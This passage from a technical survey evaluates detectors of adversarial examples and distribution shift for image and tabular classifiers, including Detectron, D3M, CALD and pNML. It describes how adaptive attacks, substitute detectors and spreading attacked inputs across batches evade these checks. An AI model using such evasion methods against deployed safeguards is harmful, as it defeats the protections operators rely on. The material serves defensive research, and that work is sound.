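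ERD scores an input by averaging the distance between the class probabilities from every pair of copies. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so two copies that give (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) are 0.85 apart.

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data form clusters of similar size and each cluster belongs to one class. They think the size requirement is stricter than necessary, and report that ERD still worked when there were far fewer new images than images of any familiar class.

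In their main tests, half of the unlabelled images belonged to new classes. They scored a separate set of images, half of which also belonged to new classes. The false-alarm figures in the table are the share of normal images that the method rejects when it catches 95% of the new ones.

| Familiar and new classes | AUROC, ordinary ensemble | AUROC, ERD | False alarms, ordinary ensemble | False alarms, ERD |
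|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 31% | 27% |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 61% | 43% |
| Two halves of CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 65% | 59% |

ERD had an AUROC of 1.00 at distinguishing images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but several other methods did about as well on that easy task. ERD did better than an ordinary ensemble on harder tests, though a detector that rejects 43% of normal images would be hard to use in practice.

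Detecting a new class also differs from detecting an attack, because the correct label for an adversarial photograph is still on the model's list of labels. The arbitrary label given to one of the fine-tuned copies would happen to be the correct one.

### Sampling instead of retraining

The Detectron needs the training data and a new round of training for every set of test inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which needs neither once the base model is in use. The base model ends in a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a mean and a variance for each logit instead of a single value.

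D3M generates an alternative set of labels for the whole batch by sampling logits from these distributions, converting them to probabilities, and sampling a label for each input from those probabilities. It repeats this many times and keeps the highest rate of disagreement with the base model. It raises an alarm if that rate exceeds a high percentile of the rates on normal batches.

Sampling is a weaker way to find contradictions than training for them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled logits usually lead to the same answer as the base model, because only the last layer varies. They therefore draw each label at random, after adjusting the softmax temperature, instead of taking the most likely one.

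This step makes D3M depend on confidence. If the logits hardly vary and the temperature is 1, the chance that a random label contradicts the prediction is one minus the confidence. That is 10% at a confidence of 0.90 but only 0.3% at 0.997. An attack that raises confidence would then lower the disagreement rate, unless it also made the logits vary unusually widely.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three natural shifts as the Detectron and on hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report detection rates competitive with established methods when a shift reduced accuracy, and few false alarms when it didn't.

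### Reading the loss instead of the contradictions

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, which adapts disagreement training to prior-fitted networks. These are pretrained models for tabular data. Such a network takes the labelled training rows together with the new rows and predicts the new labels in one pass, without changing its weights. There is no task-specific training run to repeat, so CALD briefly trains only the decoder, the final layers that turn internal features into predictions.

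That training teaches the network to predict the right labels on an "anchor" set of normal rows and to contradict its own predictions on the new batch, again through the disagreement cross-entropy. After 50 steps, CALD measures the loss on the anchor set rather than the number of changed predictions, and a low loss is the warning sign.

This may seem backwards, but it follows from how the two goals interact. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss, and η the step size. A single step changes the anchor loss by about

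−η (‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩)

The inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ measures how closely the two gradients align. On a normal batch, the network has to unlearn correct answers, which conflicts with getting the anchor rows right, so the inner product is negative. If ‖g_a‖² is 1 and the inner product is −0.6, the anchor loss falls by only 0.4η. On a shifted batch, disagreeing on the batch hardly interferes with getting the anchor rows right, so the inner product is near zero and the anchor loss falls by about η.

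Nguyen and colleagues prove that this produces a lower anchor loss under extreme shifts. They checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets, and none met it. They then measured the interaction between the gradients directly, and it went in the predicted direction on nine of the ten.

They also varied the shift in an artificial problem with two input variables. Rotating the boundary between the classes caused errors, and detection rose from chance to perfect as the rotation increased. Moving the inputs along the boundary caused no errors. CALD stayed near chance for small movements but raised alarms for large ones, so it doesn't fully distinguish harmful shifts from harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

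The main evaluation used two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, with batches of 128 inputs from 14 datasets. Some were ordinary tables, and others were images or texts that a pretrained model had converted to lists of features. Seven of the shifts cut accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven did little harm or none. These are averages over each group of seven:

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
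|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Largest softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (a score based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |

Nguyen and colleagues claim that their method has the best trade-off of those they compared. These averages support the claim for TabICL but not for TabPFN, where GradOrth does about as well on the harmful shifts and better on the benign ones. The choice of network mattered a lot on some datasets. On Camelyon17, CALD raised alarms on every shifted batch with TabICL but on only 19% with TabPFN, perhaps because TabPFN's decoder is much smaller.

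They also chose the learning rates for this comparison using data they knew to be shifted, which a defender wouldn't have. Their proven limit on false alarms, about 7% with 50 calibration runs, therefore doesn't apply to these figures. They report similar average detection with one fixed learning rate.

### One attacked input in a batch

The Detectron, D3M and CALD all test a whole batch of inputs at once. That suits a hospital checking whether its model still works after a change of equipment, but an attacker may need only one wrong answer. If one image in a batch of 50 has been attacked and the rest are normal, the attacked image can raise the disagreement rate by at most two percentage points.

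To see how little that is, suppose the CDCs contradict every attacked image and 20% of normal ones, each independently of the others. These numbers are invented and favor the detector. The 95th percentile for normal batches of 50 images is then 15 contradictions, so 16 or more raise an alarm.

| Attacked images among 50 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 84% |

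A single attacked image in a batch barely changes the chance of an alarm, even though the CDCs always disagree on it. An attacker with ten images could therefore put each in a separate batch to make an alarm less likely.

The defender could ignore the batch rate and reject exactly the images that the CDCs contradict, as Rejectron does. Every contradicted clean image would then be a false alarm. The false alarm rate would be 20% in the invented example, or about 50% if the defender followed the advice to stop at about half. The Detectron can work with such high contradiction rates because it only compares them between batches.

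ERD avoids part of this problem because it gives each input its own score. Its models still need an unlabelled set that contains the new kind of input they must detect, and in the main tests such inputs made up half of that set. A single adversarial image among thousands of ordinary ones would influence the training much less.

### Would an attacked image be easy to contradict?

Small perturbations fit the Detectron's assumption because they change the input but not the true label. Its detection rates may not carry over to them, however, since every rate reported above comes from a natural shift or an unfamiliar class. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly place adversarial inputs outside CALD's scope.

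Training a CDC to contradict the base model should be easier on successful adversarial examples than on ordinary images. The base model is usually right about an ordinary image, so a CDC has to learn something false to contradict it. When an attack has made the base model misclassify a cat, a CDC can contradict it by predicting the true label, which all the correctly labelled cats in the training set support.

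The earlier example with two features shows how small the necessary change can be. The weaker attack pushed the faint feature to −1.1, just enough to change network A's answer from cat to dog. If network A is the base model, a CDC only has to lower the weight of the faint feature from 1 to below 0.91 to answer cat. Both networks still give the same label to any clean image whose two features agree.

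But if the attack pushes the faint feature to −2, the weight must fall below 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues found that the faint features in a real network also help to classify ordinary images, so relying on them less may reduce accuracy. Training stops early once accuracy has dropped by more than five points, whether or not the CDC disagrees with the original model about the attacked image.

Confidence is a more direct obstacle. The next table repeats the invented cat, dog and horse logits from the discussion of confidence scores. It adds the predicted class's lead over the second-highest class and the disagreement cross-entropy, both of which matter at the start of disagreement training.

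| Input | Prediction | Lead | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | cat | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| Foreign image | cat | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| Attacked cat, just past the boundary | dog | 0.2 | 1.86 |
| Attacked cat, top two logits swapped | dog | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| Attacked cat, deep in the wrong class | dog | 6.0 | 6.50 |

A small change to the model is enough to change its prediction on the foreign image or the weakly attacked cat. The confidently misclassified cat starts three times as far from disagreement as the clean photograph. Training still lowers its top logit, because the gradient of the loss on that logit equals the predicted probability, which is close to 1 when the model is very confident. But the Detectron relies on short training, which may end before a lead of 6 has disappeared.

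If so, the CDCs would disagree with the original model less often on attacked images than on normal ones. The Detectron raises an alarm only when the disagreement rate is unusually high, so a batch full of confident attacks could look more normal than a clean batch and go undetected. This would be the same failure that gave softmax confidence an AUROC below 0.5 against PGD. The outcome depends on whether the support from correctly labelled cats outweighs the larger lead, and the logits alone aren't enough to determine that.

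The results on natural shifts are little evidence about confident attacks, because the models often seem to have been less confident on the shifted inputs. In the CALD comparison, plain softmax confidence raised alarms on 95% of the harmful batches, as many as CALD did. The informal argument for CALD also assumes that the network is uncertain on shifted inputs. Both methods did well under that uncertainty, which a confident attack removes.

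CALD and D3M are also limited because neither changes the layers that compute the features. If an attack gives a cat photograph the same features as a genuine dog photograph, every decoder and every sampled last layer will treat the two images identically. The Detectron retrains the whole network, so it could in principle learn to separate them by their pixels. But attacks don't always match genuine features that closely, as the success of the Mahalanobis distance against PGD on ImageNet showed.

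## Can retraining on a single input with each possible label expose an attack?

Batch tests can miss an attacker who sends one altered image among many ordinary ones. Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) scores each input separately. For each possible label, the defender starts from the base model, retrains it with the input and that label added to the training set, and records the probability the new model gives that label. CDCs don't test each alternative label because they only train away from the base model's label.

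If the model can learn only one of the labels, the training data settle the answer. If it can learn several, they don't.

### What the regret measures

Let p_i be the probability that the model retrained with label i gives to label i. The score, called the regret, is

regret = log Σ_i p_i

In this invented example, the input is a photograph of a cat and the labels are cat, dog and horse. The model retrained with "cat" gives cat a probability of 0.97, the one retrained with "dog" gives dog 0.30, and the one retrained with "horse" gives horse 0.05. These probabilities come from three different models, so they needn't add up to one. Their sum is 1.32, and the regret is the natural logarithm of that sum, about 0.28 nats. Dividing each probability by 1.32 gives pNML's prediction, which is 0.73 for cat, 0.23 for dog and 0.04 for horse.

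The name comes from a comparison in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data* (Fogel and Feder, 2018) between the learner and an imaginary competitor called a genie. The genie knows the test input's true label, but it must use the same class of models and doesn't know which input is the test input, so it trains on the training and test inputs together. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, and the regret is the learner's loss minus the genie's.

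If the photograph shows a cat, the genie's loss is 0.03 and pNML's is 0.31. If it shows a horse, the losses are 3.00 and 3.27. The gap is about 0.28 either way. Any other prediction would give at least one label less probability than pNML does, so the gap would be larger if that label were correct. pNML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

This result assumes nothing about where the input came from, so it applies to attacked images too. But it only shows that the learner stays close to the genie, which doesn't help much if the genie also gets the attacked image wrong.

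With perfect training, the regret is never negative. The base model already fits the training data as well as possible, so adding an example with label i cannot lower the probability of i. The base model's probabilities add up to one, so the retrained probabilities add up to at least one, and the regret is the logarithm of their sum. It is largest when the model fully learns every label it gets, where it equals the logarithm of the number of labels, or 1.10 nats for three labels and 2.30 for ten. The higher the regret, the more the model's answer for the input depends on which label the defender added rather than on the original training data.

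### How much of the network to retrain

The flexibility of large networks is a problem here, as it was for Rejectron. If the network fully learned every label for the extra image, all inputs would have the maximum regret and the score would be useless.

Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, deals with this by retraining only part of the network. In a test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, retraining the last two layers gave an average regret of 0.14 on ordinary test images, compared with 0.23 for all the layers. These are base-10 logarithms of sums of about 1.4 and 1.7. Retraining all the layers also lowered pNML's accuracy from 92.1% to 91.3%. The defender therefore has to choose how much retraining to allow, and the theory doesn't determine the right amount.

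### The test on attacked images

In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) tried the method on adversarial examples. Their base model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each test image and each of the ten labels, they retrained the last block of layers and the final layer for ten passes through the data.

On ordinary images, the regret was a good indicator of mistakes. About 70% of test images had a regret below 0.23 (in base 10), and pNML classified 99% of those correctly, compared with 92% of all test images.

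They attacked 500 test images with FGSM, computing the changes on a different network, ResNet-32, and relying on transfer to fool the ResNet-18. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so their largest budget of 0.05 is about 6.4/255 in the units used elsewhere in this report. The third column of the table gives the accuracy of the genie, the network retrained with each image's true label. The last column compares the regrets of attacked and clean images using an averaged Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

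| Budget | Base model accuracy | Genie accuracy | Mean regret (base 10) | Separation from clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 92% | 99% | 0.15 | – |
| 0.1/255 | 88% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.6/255 | 77% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1.3/255 | 68% | 86% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 6.4/255 | 26% | 53% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The mean regret dipped at the smallest budget, perhaps by chance, and then rose as the attack got stronger. At a budget of 1.3/255, the base model already misclassified nearly a third of the images, yet the mean regret was still below 0.23, the threshold below which almost all ordinary predictions were right.

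The separation was far larger for foreign images, at 2.95 for house numbers and 3.58 for random noise. Bibas and colleagues call the difference for attacked images "much more subtle". A confidence score based on the top two probabilities had a separation of 0.70 on the house numbers, slightly more than the regret had on the strongest attack. Bibas and colleagues say that this score's results for familiar and foreign images overlap almost entirely.

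They did not report an AUROC for attacked images, but we can estimate one. If the regrets of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.67 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79. A detector that caught 95% of the attacked images would also reject about 69% of the clean ones. Real regrets probably don't follow bell curves, so these figures are only rough estimates.

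The attack was weak by present standards because it was non-adaptive and the attacker didn't have access to the base model. Confidence scores can also partly detect FGSM, though they often fail against PGD, which Bibas and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't test any other score on their attacked images, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining ten times detects more than checking the base model's confidence once.

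### Why the attacker's label is easy to learn

Research on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model, suggests one reason for the small separation. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) unlearns examples by fine-tuning the model on adversarial versions of them, labeled with the model's own wrong answers.

They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and chose 5,000 of its training images at random. For each one, they looked for an adversarial example as close as possible to the original. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 passes in three ways:

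- On the whole training set plus the adversarial examples, test accuracy stayed close to that of a control run without them.
- On only the 5,000 originals plus the adversarial examples, it fell slightly.
- On the adversarial examples alone, it fell further, but the network still classified most test images correctly, even though every label it had trained on was wrong.

The paper's summary that accuracy "does not deteriorate" is too strong for the third version, but several control experiments support the main finding. Accuracy fell more when the researchers gave the same adversarial images a different wrong label, put the attack's label on the unaltered photographs, or put that label on photographs with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. The specific pairing of an adversarial image with the answer the network already gave protected the network's accuracy.

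Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say this is because such an example doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. The result also fits the idea that many attacks exploit non-robust features, since the network already uses those features to reach its wrong answer.

One of pNML's retraining runs pairs the input with the label the base model already predicts. When the defender adds an attacked image of a cat with the label "dog", the network already answers "dog", so learning the label barely changes it. The same is true of a clean cat image with the label "cat". In both cases, the base model's label contributes a probability close to one to the sum, so this term reveals little about whether the input was attacked.

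The useful information should therefore be how easily the network can learn another label, especially the true one. As with CDCs, the correctly labelled cats in the training data should make "cat" easier to learn for an attacked image of a cat than a false label is for a clean one. This is an inference from the two studies. Neither measured it, and the AMUN experiments didn't include a run with the true labels.

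Here are three invented cases. The first repeats the earlier example.

| Input | p for cat | p for dog | p for horse | Sum | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| Attacked cat, true label easy to learn | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| Attacked cat, true label hard to learn | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.16 |

In the second case, the regret exposes the attack. In the third, the attacked image looks safer than the clean one, because the network hasn't learned "cat" by the time retraining stops.

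The genie column in the earlier table shows how often retraining with the true label made the network give that label, which is some evidence about which case is more common. On clean images, retraining raised accuracy from 92% to 99%, repairing about seven in eight of the base model's mistakes. At an attack strength of 1.3/255, it repaired a little over half of the mistakes at that strength, and at 6.4/255 only 36% (27 of 74 percentage points). These shares assume that retraining didn't spoil any correct answers. The true label therefore became harder to learn as the attack grew stronger, even though the attack was only transferred FGSM.

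That makes it less likely that support from the training data will quickly restore the true label. Detection could still work, because the true label only has to be easier to learn on an attacked image than false labels are on a clean one, and the mean regret did rise at the larger budgets. Retraining for longer, or retraining more layers, would probably restore the true label on more attacked images, but the thesis results suggest that it would also help the network learn false labels on clean ones.

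Even a good measure of how hard it is to retrain the model on a different label would flag some clean images. The defender doesn't know which label is true, so the score has to consider every alternative. If a blurred cat could pass for a dog, the model would also be easy to retrain to label it a dog.

### A formula for the last layer

Retraining once per label is slow. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid it by changing only the last layer on paper. They treat that layer as a least-squares fit, for which one extra example changes the weights by a known amount. If b_i is the base model's probability for label i, the regret is then

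regret = log Σ_i b_i / (b_i + b_i^s (1 − b_i))

The number s lies between 0 and 1 and measures how unusual the input's features are. With x as the list of features and X as the table of training features, one row per image,

s = h / (1 + h), where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, because both give more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. The formula therefore combines two familiar signals, the base model's confidence and the distance of the features from the training data. When s is close to 0, each term is close to b_i, so the sum is close to 1 and the regret is close to 0.

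The next table applies the formula to the invented logits from the discussion of confidence scores, in nats.

| Input | Largest softmax probability | Regret at s = 0.1 | Regret at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.844 | 0.040 | 0.268 |
| Foreign image | 0.486 | 0.069 | 0.326 |
| Attacked cat, just past the boundary | 0.518 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| Attacked cat, deep in the wrong class | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.071 |

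At equal values of s, the confidently misclassified cat has by far the lowest regret. It would need an s of about 0.41 to match the regret of a clean cat with s = 0.1. The detector could therefore catch a confident attack only if the attack also made the features much more unusual.

Bibas and colleagues note that when the base model gives one label a probability of 1, the regret is 0 however unusual the features are. They present this as a reason to trust such a prediction, since one more example would hardly change it. That is reasonable for an ordinary image far from the decision boundary, but a regret of 0 would be a serious weakness if PGD had pushed the image far past the boundary.

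Bibas and colleagues tested the formula on 74 combinations of familiar and foreign images, and it improved on existing methods in nearly all of them. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the foreign images, the AUROC rose from 0.826 with plain softmax to 0.962 with the formula. They did not test adversarial examples, but they listed attack detection as a possible future use.

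The 2024 thesis also describes a version between the formula and full retraining, which keeps the features fixed and trains a new last layer for each label. In another test on natural images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Bibas set each detector to accept 10% of photographs of scenes such as bridges. At that setting, the retrained layer accepted and correctly labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with at most 67% for the six other methods.

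Like CALD and D3M, neither version changes the features, so neither can expose an attack that matches the features of a genuine dog.

### Adjusting the image instead of the weights

*Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Pesso, Bibas and Feder, 2021) also tries each label, but changes the input image instead of the model's weights. For each label, the method moves the image one small step in the direction that should make the model favour that label, then records the probability the model gives it. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives a prediction, as in ordinary pNML. The base model must already be trained on adversarial examples, because otherwise the small steps could worsen its predictions on clean images.

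The method depends on a coarse step having different effects for the true label and the attacker's. A strong attack has already taken many careful steps to raise the probability of the wrong label, so one more coarse step towards that label may gain nothing or overshoot. A coarse step towards the true label is more likely to help, because the region where the model answers correctly is larger and more stable. In one test that offers slight support for this, replacing the single step with four finer ones, which should overshoot less, lowered the method's accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 67.3% to 66.9%.

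This is mainly a defence, since it is meant to correct the answer rather than reject the input. The next table gives accuracy under the strongest attack that Pesso and colleagues report for each setting.

| Data and budget | Base model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 (about 8/255) | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 42.9% | 48.6% |
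| ImageNet, 8/255 | 16% | 19% |

The gains are modest and not equally well supported. The largest, on ImageNet at 4/255, comes from the only setting not tested with an adaptive attack. The ImageNet gain at 8/255 amounts to three images out of 100. The CIFAR-10 result is the most convincing because it held up against an attack designed for the method, although accuracy on clean images fell from 89.7% to 88.1%. Against plain FGSM, the method did slightly worse than the base model alone, which fits the explanation that it exploits attacks that have already converged.

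Pesso and colleagues also suggest using the regret, calculated from the same probabilities, to detect attacks, but leave this to future work. Suppose an attacked cat gets 0.85 for "dog" after a step towards dog, and 0.80 for "cat" after a step towards cat. Those two labels alone add up to 1.65, a regret of 0.50 nats. On a clean cat, a model trained to resist small changes should give "dog" a much lower probability after a step towards dog, so the regret should be lower.

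## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Almost every detection rate so far was measured against an attacker who ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that such a rate can mean little. They used their L2 attack against ten detectors from seven papers, first ignoring the detector and then trying to fool both it and the base model. They also measured how much the images had to change, because a detector that forces an attacker to make visible changes is of some use even if the attack succeeds.

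### Ten detectors

| What the detector relied on | Attack that ignored the detector | Attack on the detector as well |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | All succeeded, with 10% more distortion |
| A second network that inspects the image | 98% accurate on MNIST | All succeeded, with 13% more distortion |
| A second network that inspects inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded, with 34% more distortion |
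| The image's later principal components | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| A classifier that sees only the first principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Over 90% false alarms | Not needed |
| A statistical test on a whole set of images | Missed sets of attacked images | Not needed |
| How close the features are to those of the predicted class | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST, with 86% more distortion |
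| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeeded, with much more distortion |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded, with no extra distortion |

Some early successes came from quirks of the data. Attacked MNIST digits stood out in the last principal components, which are the directions in which a set of images varies least. This happened because the pixels at the edge of a clean image are nearly always zero, and attacks tend to change them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them.

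The statistical test is relevant to the batch methods described earlier. It compared a set of known clean images with a set that was either all clean or all attacked, the most favourable conditions for a batch test. It still missed a set of 100 attacked digits and, on CIFAR-10, a set of 10,000 attacked photographs, so a large batch does not help if the test measures the wrong thing.

Attackers didn't need access to the detector itself. Carlini and Wagner also trained a substitute detector on half of the training data and used it to attack a detector trained on the other half. Against the detector with the extra class, 98% of these attacks succeeded, with only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack on an undefended network.

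### How dropout disagreement fared

One of the ten detectors works much like an ensemble. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, so each run uses a slightly different model. The detector runs the network 30 times and adds up, over all classes, the variance of the predicted probability. If half the runs predict cat with probability 0.9 and dog with 0.1, and the other half predict the reverse, the score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 kept the false alarm rate below 1%.

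The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then designed images to get the same wrong label from many random versions of the network, and 98% of those attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly secure.

Evading the detector required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible and below the 1.74 produced by changing every value in the image by 8/255.

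The attack is difficult because the attacker can't know which parts of the network will be switched off. An image that works regardless is nearly as hard to make as one that transfers to a separately trained network, and 90% of the MNIST images made this way also fooled a dropout network trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", although an attacker willing to make the extra effort could still evade it.

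### A robust detector is almost a robust classifier

Tramèr explains why good detectors are so hard to build. He proves that anyone with a detector robust up to a distance ε could use it to build a classifier robust up to ε/2. As before, a robust detector may reject altered images but must accept the clean one and never give a wrong label, while a robust classifier must label the clean image and all the altered ones correctly.

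The classifier works as follows on an input x̂:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, give its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust within distance ε of a clean image x with true label y, and an attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, it assigns the label y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

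If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of the clean image. The detector accepted it, and a robust detector never accepts a wrong label at that distance, so the label is y. The classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector is robust, so its error rate at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε.

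For example, if the L∞ budget is 8/255 and a pixel's clean value is 100, an attacker with half the budget could move it to 104. The search would then cover 100 to 108, which includes the clean value and stays within 8 steps of it.

A detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 (a robust accuracy of 90%) therefore implies that a classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

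This classifier would take too much computation to run. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move up to four whole-number steps in either direction, which gives nine options per value, so an exhaustive search would cover about 10^2931 images. But the construction uses no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers today are limited by data rather than computing power.

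Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose the attacker moves the pixel from 100 to 108. The classifier labels 104 correctly because it is within four steps of 100. Since 104 is also within four steps of 108, the detector rejects 108 if the classifier gives it a different label.

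### Twelve of fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the results of 14 published detectors were plausible. He estimated the robust accuracy implied by each detector's results and compared it with that of the best known classifier at half the budget. Where a paper gave only detection rates, he added up the false alarms, the missed attacks and the base model's ordinary errors, and subtracted the total from 100%. For one detector, 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors gave a robust accuracy of at least 56%.

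Twelve of the 14 implied a better classifier than anyone had built. Five examples:

| Detector tested on | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 (the original Mahalanobis detector) | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

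The first three would have been breakthroughs in classification, which none of the papers claimed. The fourth is also among the twelve, though a lead of two points is plausible. The last is one of the two detectors that passed. Passing is weak evidence for a detector, since a modest claim can also be false.

Most of the inflated figures came from non-adaptive attacks, which Tramèr treated as worst-case. Some of those results may not have been presented as worst-case in the original papers. The detector with the 56% figure had been tested against an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 4.0, but the best classifier reached only 10% at a budget of 2.0. The detector's MNIST test allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. At that budget an attacker can turn one digit into another, so an attack that the detector mostly caught can't have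 been strong.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular detector fails, or that robust detection is impossible. A detector could exceed the check's limit and still be as robust as claimed if huge amounts of computation at test time improve robustness, which nobody has ruled out. The theorem also allows detection to be somewhat easier than classification, by a factor of two in the budget. The best provable results match that factor closely. One detector has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and one classifier has 39% at 4/255. The check needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image. It also can't be applied to a paper that reports only an AUROC.

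### Attacks that also seek stability

The study by Kalita and Singh shows what an adaptive test adds. Their detector makes six mild edits to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. It then computes

consistency = ½ × (share of edits that keep the label) + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

If five of six edits keep the label and confidence changes by 0.08 on average, the consistency is 0.88. Low consistency suggests an attack, because some of the edits, such as blurring, partly undo an attacker's changes and so should be more likely to change the prediction on an attacked image than on a clean one.

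Against non-adaptive PGD on fourteen CIFAR-10 networks, this worked far better than softmax confidence, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the test. The AUROCs for separating attacked from clean images were:

| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise edit only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
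| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Change in features under the edits | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Consistency got worse as the budget grew, and an inequality from the same paper may explain why. An edit can change the predicted class only if the top logit's lead is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits. In the earlier invented example, the clean cat had a lead of 2, so an edit must move its logits by at least 1.4 to change the label. The cat deep in the wrong class had a lead of 6, so its logits must move by at least 4.2. A stronger attack puts the image further from the boundary, so an edit must change the logits more to flip the label. Faint noise apparently doesn't change them enough, since the strongly attacked images were more stable under noise than clean ones.

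Kalita and Singh then ran an adaptive version of the attack on four of the networks. It was designed to produce a wrong label that would also stay the same after the six edits, with a weight controlling how much this stability counted.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC, attacked against clean | AUROC, wrong against right answers on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
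| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

With the highest weight, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, but the attack also nearly stopped working, changing the labels of only 6% and 9% of the images. Most of the images with such normal detector scores kept their original labels, so the low AUROC doesn't mean the attacker has won. The attacker could also have chosen a lower weight, which is why the low success rate doesn't show that the network is safe.

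The AUROC is the share of clean images that look less suspicious than an attacked image, averaged over all the attacked images. At 4/255 with the highest weight, the 6% of attacked images that fooled the network could all have looked more suspicious than every clean image. The AUROC would still be 0.09 if the other 94% looked more suspicious than only 3% of clean images on average. That row therefore doesn't show whether the detector catches the images that fool the network.

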